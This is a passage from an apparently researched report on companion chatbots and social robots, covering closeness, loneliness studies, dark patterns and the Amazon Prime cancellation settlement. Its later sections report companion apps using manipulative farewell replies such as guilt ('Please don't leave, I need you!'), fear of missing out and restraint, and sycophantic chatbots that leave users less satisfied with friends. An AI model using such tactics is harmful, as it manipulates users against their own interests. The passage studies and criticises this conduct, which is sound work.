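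When all participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI after deep talk (4.48) than to a person (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to people, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers measured self-disclosure by counting words about the self, emotions and relationships, and the AI's deep-talk answers contained more of them. Participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words, and used more of them in return. The link was modest, explaining about 6% of the variation in closeness, and counting words is a crude way to measure intimacy. The AI, answering as invented students, disclosed more than the real students did, perhaps because real people take a risk when they open up to a stranger.

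The researchers told other participants that their partner was an AI, whether or not it was. They felt less close to the partner (an average of 3.72, against 4.17 in the matching deep-talk groups who believed their partner was human) and wrote shorter answers. The AI's advantage also disappeared. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is slightly stronger than its statistics support, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was inconclusive.

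Users of companion products already know they are talking to an AI, so on this evidence the products can't count on outdoing human friends. But closeness still grew by about one point among students who knew they were reading an AI's answers, compared with 1.3 points among those who thought the same answers came from a person. Knowing reduced the effect by perhaps a quarter. The "treasured memory" in the answers drew the first group closer even though they knew it belonged to nobody. A notice saying "I am an AI" is worth having, but it won't prevent attachment. The label probably puts off people who choose to buy a companion less than it does students who joined a study.

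The answers also didn't respond to anything the participants had written, so contingent replies (ones that depend on what the user has just said) can't have caused the closeness in this experiment. Such replies may matter more later on, when a partner who never responds to what the user says would become tiresome.

Self-disclosure by a product can also backfire. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people working with a robot revealed less about themselves when the robot disclosed more. The robot had shared details of fictional conversations with other people, and the researchers suspect that participants concluded it might also repeat what they said. A maker that wants users to confide would do better to have the product talk about itself than about other users.

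### Expressions of need

Some companions behave as if they need the user. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes an experiment in which people guessed how many jelly beans were in a jar while a small humanoid robot tried to influence them. The robot was significantly more persuasive when it said that using its guess "would make me happy" than when it said that its computer vision had counted the beans. The robot's happiness has no bearing on the number of beans, so the result is a reason for concern about taking shopping advice from robots.

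Over a longer relationship, need can turn into a sense of obligation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who realised that the chatbot's existence depended on their conversations and worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. Other Replika users have described guilt at "abandoning" a companion by leaving their account idle. Some companions make this worse by saying they feel hurt or afraid, and some apps do the same in their farewell messages.

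These accounts come from people who felt strongly enough to post them online, so they don't show how common the guilt is. Knox and colleagues present the wider harms as hypotheses for others to test. But the reaction predates sophisticated AI. In the 1990s, children grieved for neglected Tamagotchis, egg-sized toys with a few pixels for a face.

### Is cuteness a dark pattern?

In 2019 Lacey and Caudwell argued that cuteness in home robots is a dark pattern. According to Perugia and colleagues, Lacey and Caudwell claimed that a cute robot may tempt people to start using it before they have thought about the terms of service, that babyish features can hide data collection because a robot's big eyes often contain its cameras, and that the robot's pretended weakness gives owners an illusion of control. In Victoria University of Wellington's *Emotional intelligence comes at a cost* (2017), Lacey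 had compared the pleasure of cuteness to the "hit" from gambling or drugs and suggested that people trade away future privacy for it.

Few studies have tested the argument directly. *Qualitative Observational Video-Based Study on Perceived Privacy in Social Robots* showed videos of three robots to 50 people, who judged PLEO, a cute animal-like robot, to be more respectful of privacy than the childlike Pepper and the mechanical-looking TIAGo. The study suggests that cuteness may make people more willing to share data, but it didn't measure whether they shared any, and the robots differ in many ways besides cuteness. Among the experiments that Perugia and colleagues review, two found that cute robots seem more trustworthy and one found no difference.

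Lacey and Caudwell acknowledge that the appeal of cute products is short-lived. Even a brief effect could influence a robot's privacy settings, though, because people often choose them once, on the day they unpack the robot, when its charm is strongest.

Calling cuteness itself a dark pattern goes too far. A dark pattern has to get users to do something they wouldn't otherwise choose, and many people would choose a cute robot knowing it has cameras. The term fits better when a maker uses a cute face to disguise a camera, or has the robot droop sadly when its owner declines to share data.

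The law scholar Ryan Calo gave a similar warning in June 2026, in the Wall Street Journal article *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*. His example was the Familiar, a soft, furry robot about the size of a dog, from one of the creators of the Roomba. It ambles from room to room, forms bonds with the household and logs information about its owners. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), Calo wrote that the basic problem with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it". On this account, the danger is the maker's continuing control, and cuteness matters because it makes people forget about that control. The robotic seal Paro is just as cute, but its maker has no remote connection to the room where it is used.

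### Social dark patterns and levels of deception

Alberts and colleagues extend the idea from cuteness to anything that addresses people as if it were a person, including phone notifications. They surveyed 80 smartphone users about times when they had disliked how a system spoke to them. Eleven of these users then collected examples for a week and took part in interviews and workshops. The researchers identified four manipulative tactics: playing on the user's emotions, being pushy, mothering the user and being passive-aggressive. Participants also disliked obviously false personal concern, which suggests that crude attempts at it put people off. Because the researchers asked for bad experiences, the study can't show how often the tactics occur or how well they work.

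A nudge, such as a reminder to go for a run, typically serves the user, while a dark pattern typically serves the provider. The boundary is fuzzy because a provider can usually describe its own interest as the user's, so it also matters whether the user knew about and agreed to both the goal and the method. Someone who installs a fitness app has agreed to encouragement, but probably not to simulated sulking.

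Babel and colleagues' draft framework has four levels of "anthropomorphic deception", meaning design that misleads users about how humanlike a system is.

| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A robot vacuum that doesn't speak |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Aims of its own, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
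| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | Replika telling users that it loves or misses them |

They think level 1 should be standard and level 3 acceptable only in rare cases, such as keeping a suicidal person alive until help arrives. They want users to give informed consent to every level in a real conversation, not through a clause in the terms of service.

The framework is easy to apply to a script. A speaker that responds to a lost match with "that's a tough result" makes no claim to feelings, while one that says it is heartbroken has reached level 3. But the levels classify what a machine claims, and attachment depends only loosely on those claims. The students in Kleinert and colleagues' study grew closer to a partner they knew was an AI, and people grieved for Tamagotchis, which never spoke. A company could therefore keep its product at level 1 and still make it very hard to give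 up.

### When buyers want warmth

Makers can reasonably answer that their customers are paying for warmth. Kirk and colleagues' participants found warm models more engaging and likeable throughout the study, and a cold companion would be a bad product. Someone who lives alone may buy a companion just to hear a kind voice.

People can want something and also wish that they didn't. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. A product can serve the first wish at the expense of the second. A commenter on the launch video for Eilik, a baby-like robot, expressed a similar conflict by writing "I don't need it" several times before ending with "I NEED" it. First-day enthusiasm also overstates how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later, so a maker that tunes its product on first impressions will make it warmer than its long-term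 users would choose.

It is hard to tell from how a product behaves whether its maker was trying to please users or to keep them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the same moderate dose was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, so makers with either aim could build identical chatbots. They would differ in how they chose the dose. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. A maker interested in good design would also measure whether users were better off after some months, and would give up some engagement if they weren't.

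Expressions of need are easier to judge than warm replies, which give the user something even if they also benefit the maker. When a chatbot says it will be lonely without the user, it appeals to a loneliness that, as far as anyone knows, doesn't exist, and the maker benefits. Some people enjoy being needed, and a toy that has to be fed is harmless enough if its owner can put it away. But a maker that wanted only to please users would let them turn these expressions off, and would not use them when someone was about to leave or decline a purchase.

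## What emotional reliance does to users

People often feel better after talking to a companion chatbot, but it is much less clear whether months of such conversations leave them better off. Most researchers have measured loneliness, the distress people feel when they have less social connection than they want. Some have also measured time spent with other people, or emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it.

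Many results in this field come as Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

**d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD**

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If two groups differ in loneliness by d = 0.2, a random member of the less lonely group will be less lonely than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

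### Relief within minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person, YouTube or only their own thoughts. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot (d = 0.25) and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person (d = 0.24). YouTube made no clear difference, and sitting alone made people lonelier. The chatbot did about as well as the person, but that person was a stranger taking part in the same study, and a friend would probably have helped more.

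In a later experiment with 1,381 people, the researchers gave the same language model three sets of instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1. A version that would only do arithmetic, grammar and unit conversions didn't reduce it. Much of the companion's advantage came from making people feel heard. So the warm manner that helps a maker create attachment also has some immediate benefit for users.

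Participants answered questions about loneliness just before and just after chatting, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. To check for this, De Freitas and colleagues ran another study in which they asked only afterwards. The benefit remained, so the relief is probably real.

The researchers tested their own chatbot with funding from Harvard Business School, so their results are independent evidence about the general idea that companion apps make people less lonely, but not about any company's product. The idea came partly from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who all believed it. Customer reviews seem to support them. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's app-store reviews, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and the reviews that mentioned it gave higher ratings. But people Replika didn't comfort may have deleted it without writing a review.

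### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in which 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Each session reduced loneliness by about six points (d = 0.20). But over the week, loneliness also fell by about 1.4 points a day among people who never chatted, compared with 0.9 in the chatbot group. The researchers suspect that the daily questions felt caring. They compared the two groups using the chatbot users' scores from straight after a session. The study shows that a chatbot can provide the same relief every day, but not that the relief builds up.

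A trial at the University of British Columbia tested for a more lasting change. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did but was no better at reducing loneliness.

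Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. That is plausible, though the trial didn't test it. Another advantage of a fellow student is that you can meet them in person. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, cautioned that students have many chances to socialise and that a companion might do more for isolated older people.

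In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With roughly 90 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as d = 0.2.

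People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more. The main measure captured the size of the effect but not whether it was good or bad, so someone who found Replika very helpful to their friendships scored the same as someone who found it very harmful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. That is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for everybody, though these users had not chosen Replika and may never have grown attached to it.

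Kirk and colleagues' trial likewise found no detectable effect on loneliness. The most favourable result comes from a different kind of product, a wellbeing app called Flourish. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students became less lonely over a semester with or without the app, but those who had it improved faster. Flourish aims to improve mental health, whereas a companion can succeed commercially without doing so. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on humanlike chatbots, treats the evidence for structured therapy chatbots as stronger than the evidence for companions.

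### Heavy use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They collected more than 300,000 messages.

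Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent socialising, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both.

The first version of the paper reported that people using voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. The adjustment is questionable because the format affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. A revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

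The paper's best-known finding is that people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. The link with dependence was the strongest. But because participants chose how long to chat, the finding doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. Someone going through a breakup that month, for example, might both chat more and become lonelier. Even the heaviest user spent only 28 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.3 for the average participant, and most participants had never used a companion chatbot.

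An accompanying analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, led by Jason Phang of OpenAI, found that social conversation made up only a small fraction of it. We therefore can't learn much about the few people who use ChatGPT for company from an average across all users. Four of the trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, so the trial isn't independent of the maker. Still, a company would have little reason to advertise a link between heavy use of its product and loneliness.

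### A year of use

A longer survey can follow people who took up chatbots for their own reasons. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

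Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that those who increased their use felt more isolated in the following survey. The second finding, which would make this a vicious circle, depends on a single question about isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection.

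Dunn suggested in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a chatbot would be slow to change. That may explain why the result appeared on only one measure, but the result could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship at the follow-up and to disclose more to them. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person (correlations of about −0.15) and had lower wellbeing.

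The indirect link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, through seeing less of friends, was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey. They adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier, but the data can't show whether chatting led people to see less of their friends or the other way around. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't return for the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

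In an earlier study of 1,131 Character.AI users by the same Stanford group, intense use went with lower wellbeing mainly in people with few friends and relatives to confide in, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The link was strongest among those who came for companionship. Other intense users who found it meaningful did well. The group surveyed everyone only once, so the data can't show whether companions worsen loneliness, as the title suggests they may. People with few friends and low wellbeing may instead turn to Character.AI because nothing else has helped.

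The study also found that fewer than 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the site, yet about half described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Researchers who sort people by stated purpose will therefore miss much emotional reliance.

### Two weeks without AI

To study cause and effect, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

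Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations further in the 14-day group than in the other group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although ChatGPT's records showed no clear difference in use between the groups by then. There was no detectable change in general wellbeing, emotional state or hours worked.

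The result is surprising because most participants weren't using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think that AI replaces small requests for help that also keep people in touch. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. If this is right, a speaker that helps with recipes could make its owner slightly lonelier even if the owner isn't attached to it.

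Three limitations make the effect provisional. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who agreed to two weeks without AI may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, although a reanalysis that allowed for this difference gave similar results. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on it most.

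### Turning to a chatbot before a friend

Loneliness scores could fail to reflect a change in how people regard one another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group (d = 0.20), though they saw other people just as much.

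The difference seems to come from how people compare the chatbot with other humans. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI, and the sycophantic chatbot reduced that gap to 0.13. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that a friend or partner would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18), and to feel more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). A husband whose smart speaker has affirmed his complaint may not bother to raise it with his wife.

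Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that preferences shifted after even less contact. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only people who had chosen AI rated its support above a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

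Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI, which appears to be the trial by Fang and colleagues, judging by its size, design and shared authors. Daily conversations shifted people's stated preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. This doesn't show that people called their friends less often, but it does suggest how reliance could begin by accident, when someone opens a chatbot to write an email and ends up telling it about their day.

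Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes another 2026 experiment by Dunn's group, in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it in real life. The AI's usual agreeableness didn't spoil the real conversation for them, even when it went differently from the rehearsal.

### Robots and speakers for older people

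Older people living alone or in care homes have more to gain from a companion than students do, and researchers have given them robots for decades. The trials are mostly small. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants. The products included social robots, a voice assistant and computerised brain training.

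Depression fell slightly compared with the control groups, by 0.25 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.02 to 0.48. But programmes built around mental exercises gave more consistent results than those built around companionship, so companionship may not have been what helped.

Only three trials measured loneliness, and their results differed so much that the pooled estimate is almost useless. It was a reduction of 0.67, with an interval running from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, which includes both a huge benefit and a huge harm. Gou and colleagues found no significant effect, but the result is too imprecise to show whether there is one.

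Individual trials of robot animals are more encouraging. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, Sony's robot dog Aibo and the robotic seal Paro each reduced loneliness in a controlled trial. The evidence on agitation was mixed, with small improvements in three of five trials of robot pets.

*Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes an 18-month study of 30 care-home residents with dementia, some of whom had sessions with Paro, a robot seal, and others with a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to Paro, showed more positive expressions and reported less loneliness. Both groups interacted more with staff, so some of the social benefit came from having any cuddly object to talk about. The sample was small, but the stuffed lion was a good comparison. Since Paro is offline, the study suggests that a robot can comfort people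 without collecting data about them for a company.

Smart speakers are closer to the products that retailers sell. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that among 291 older people living alone, frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. But participants chose how often to use it, and people whose mood is improving may be more inclined to talk to a speaker. The review also covers a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain, in which loneliness fell among those who followed an enhanced set of voice-assistant routines. The other group also had a voice assistant but followed a different routine, so the study can't show the effect of owning one.

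The benefits of a companion robot can be hard to separate from those of human contact. In a four-week trial in and around Tokyo, Murayama and Takase gave a robot called BOCCO emo to lonely people over 65 who lived alone (*Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, 2025). The robot reminded them of daily tasks and connected them with human operators and relatives, so any benefit could have come from that human contact.

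None of the eight trials that Gou and colleagues pooled tested ElliQ, a talking robot for older people. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* notes that effective psychological treatments for loneliness already exist, including cognitive behavioural therapy and social skills training. A family choosing between a robot and one of these treatments would learn more from trials that compare the two than from trials that compare the robot with ordinary care.

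### Teenagers

Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which about three-quarters of teenagers had used a companion chatbot and more than half used one at least a few times a month. None of the trials described above enrolled schoolchildren, so much of the evidence about harm comes from what young people write online.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Another round of automated extraction left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they grouped into 53 topics.

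The posts describe comfort, practice for real relationships and a place to explore identity. They also describe lost sleep, neglected schoolwork, emotional dependence and chatbots that replaced friends. Some users complained that chatbots drifted into unwanted romantic or sexual roles. Some felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial, which fits the evidence that an "AI" label weakens closeness without removing it.

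The study is good evidence that these experiences exist and of how young people explain them. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers selected posts that mentioned problems and told the extraction model to prioritise dependence and distress. It also can't show that chatbots caused the problems, since a teenager who writes that a chatbot replaced their friends may have lost those friends before they started using it.

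The ages are also guesses. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels matched the researchers' reference labels, but the model missed about a quarter of the posts with a teenage reference label. Nobody verified any poster's age, so a 19-year-old who complains about exams and parents could easily be taken for 16.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparison is clear.

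| Study | Comparison | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot or sitting alone | 15 minutes | Lower after the chatbot |
| UBC | Chatbot or a one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | No clear difference |
| UBC | Texting a student or a chatbot | 2 weeks | Fell only after texting a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 21 days | No clear difference |
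| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of using ChatGPT | 28 days | No clear difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 14 days | Lower after the longer break |

Talking to a chatbot is better for users than doing nothing for fifteen minutes and about as good as other mild pastimes, but texting another student for two weeks does more good. The effect on any one user therefore depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. It may help someone who would otherwise lie awake alone but leave someone who would otherwise have phoned a sister worse off. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and nothing else is available. But she also points out that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

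Most trials, like Kirk and colleagues', pay people to use a chatbot they didn't choose, so they are weak evidence about attached users. Surveys of Character.AI users include attached people, but can't separate the chatbot's effects from the reasons people started using it. Researchers could address both problems by using Zhao and colleagues' method with devoted Replika users, although this would mean taking away a companion that someone depends on, which could itself do harm.

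None of these studies varied how the maker earns its money. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest by varying the chatbot's manner. After 500 people tried three versions, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A maker that follows its users' preferences could therefore end up selling the version that leaves them less satisfied with other people. To test whether one business model does more harm than another, researchers could give two groups the same companion, turn on advertising and shopping for only one group, and compare the groups' loneliness and time with friends after several months.

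## Techniques that keep users from leaving

Subscription services have long kept customers who want to leave by making it tedious to cancel. A companion chatbot can also make leaving feel unkind, because people say goodbye to it.

### The Prime cancellation case

Prime's cancellation process matters here because Alexa+ comes with the subscription. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a case accusing Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel.

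Shoppers who didn't want to join had to click a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Researchers call this confirm-shaming, or wording a refusal so that the user feels foolish or guilty for choosing it. To cancel, members had to complete a multi-step process called "Iliad", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Customers who clicked "End Membership" then had to confirm their decision three times before the membership ended, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

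The judge left the legality of that process to be decided at trial, but he had already ruled that Amazon broke the law by taking billing details before disclosing all the important terms. Amazon denied wrongdoing and settled after three days in court, according to Chain Drug Review. Regulators also alleged that Amazon had planned to simplify cancellation but reversed course when tests showed that doing so reduced subscriber numbers.

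The *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington imposes a $1 billion penalty on Amazon and sets aside $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC called this "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people, which overstates what the settlement provides. The order caps each refund at $51, however long someone had been paying, and $1.5 billion shared among 35 million people is about $43 each. Amazon also gets back whatever remains once it has paid valid claims and at least $1 billion in total.

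For ten years, Amazon must give American members a way to cancel that isn't "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and must let them cancel through the same medium they used to join. Ho reported that Amazon told the Associated Press it only had to keep its current process, so the order may mainly prevent a return to the old one. The order applies only to Amazon, and Proskauer notes that it came after an appeals court struck down the FTC's general rule on cancellation.

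The order seems to require that if Amazon lets someone join Prime by talking to Alexa, they can also leave that way. But it doesn't ban attempts to persuade a departing member to stay, and it has no rule about tone. A spoken cancellation could be quick and simple and still include a sad remark from a voice the member has grown fond of. This is hypothetical for Alexa, but it already happens in companion apps.

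### Obstacles in companion apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five popular companion apps in November 2025 by signing up, exploring the features, paying and then cancelling. They found it unclear how to unsubscribe from Replika, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu, but not from Nomi. They counted 276 dark patterns in all, including both serious obstacles and common annoyances such as pop-up advertisements.

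Other features give users something to lose. All five apps have their own currency, which can leave users with unspent "loose change". Replika, Linky and Paradot reward users for opening the app each day and track the "relationship" in levels, so users who delete the app lose their level as well as their companion.

The researchers also told each app they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and added that it would miss them. These were single messages, too few to show how often the apps do this.

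### How apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a much larger test by the Harvard group that had measured relief from loneliness. The group first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot (an old general chatbot), 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish and 11.8% of those from the group's week-long loneliness study.

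Users said goodbye in more than 50% of the longest conversations. The researchers take this as a sign that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, although any phrase is more likely to appear in a longer conversation. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that a goodbye is a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave, which tempts a company that earns from engagement to intervene.

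To test whether apps intervene when a user says goodbye, the researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges and then sent a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the app's reply. No actual user was trying to leave, so only the apps' replies were real, though the researchers call these "real farewells" in the paper's abstract.

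PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one, and it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues see its clean record as evidence that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. One app can't establish that, but it shows that a companion can let users leave. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertisements and had the highest rates, but Chai also carried them and had the lowest rate of the five, so advertising alone doesn't explain the differences.

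The researchers identified six tactics and tested five in an experiment. The table gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit, then what participants in the experiment did after saying goodbye.

| Tactic | Example | Share in audit | Time after goodbye | Messages after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
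| Claiming to be hurt ("emotional neglect") | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
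| Polite goodbye (control) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

### What "14 times more" means

In the experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of the five tactics, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

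The paper's best-known result is that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, but this figure is based on message counts and applies only to fear of missing out. People who got the polite goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages, or about one for every four people. When Jessie said it wanted "to say one more thing", people sent an average of 3.60. That is nearly 16 times as many, so "14 times" seems to refer to the increase over the baseline. They also stayed about 82 seconds longer.

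All five tactics clearly increased the time people spent and the number of messages they sent. The researchers assigned Jessie's replies at random, so the replies must have caused the difference. But the multiple looks more dramatic than it is because the baseline is a polite goodbye, which needs no answer, whereas someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and some may have been happy to carry on.

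If the tactics had the same effects in real apps as in the experiment, and appeared as often as in the audit, a rough calculation suggests they would add about 15 seconds to the average goodbye on the five apps. Most conversations in the three earlier datasets ended without a goodbye. An extra 15 seconds matters little to one user on one evening, but the maker of an app with millions of users might value it.

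### Why people stayed

The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then estimated how much of the extra engagement each feeling could account for. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which fits with people sending a quick retort. Curiosity helped to explain why appealing to fear of missing out worked. Enjoyment and guilt did not account for any of the extra engagement.

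A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared a fear-of-missing-out hook with a polite goodbye. Curiosity was higher after the hook, at about 68 points out of 100 against 51, but enjoyment was about 57 in both groups, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The measured curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds, a small part of an effect that had been 82 seconds in the first experiment. Much of the rest may be people replying because they felt a reply was expected.

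Manners played a part. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". This is roughly what Reeves and Nass would have predicted from their work on computers as social actors.

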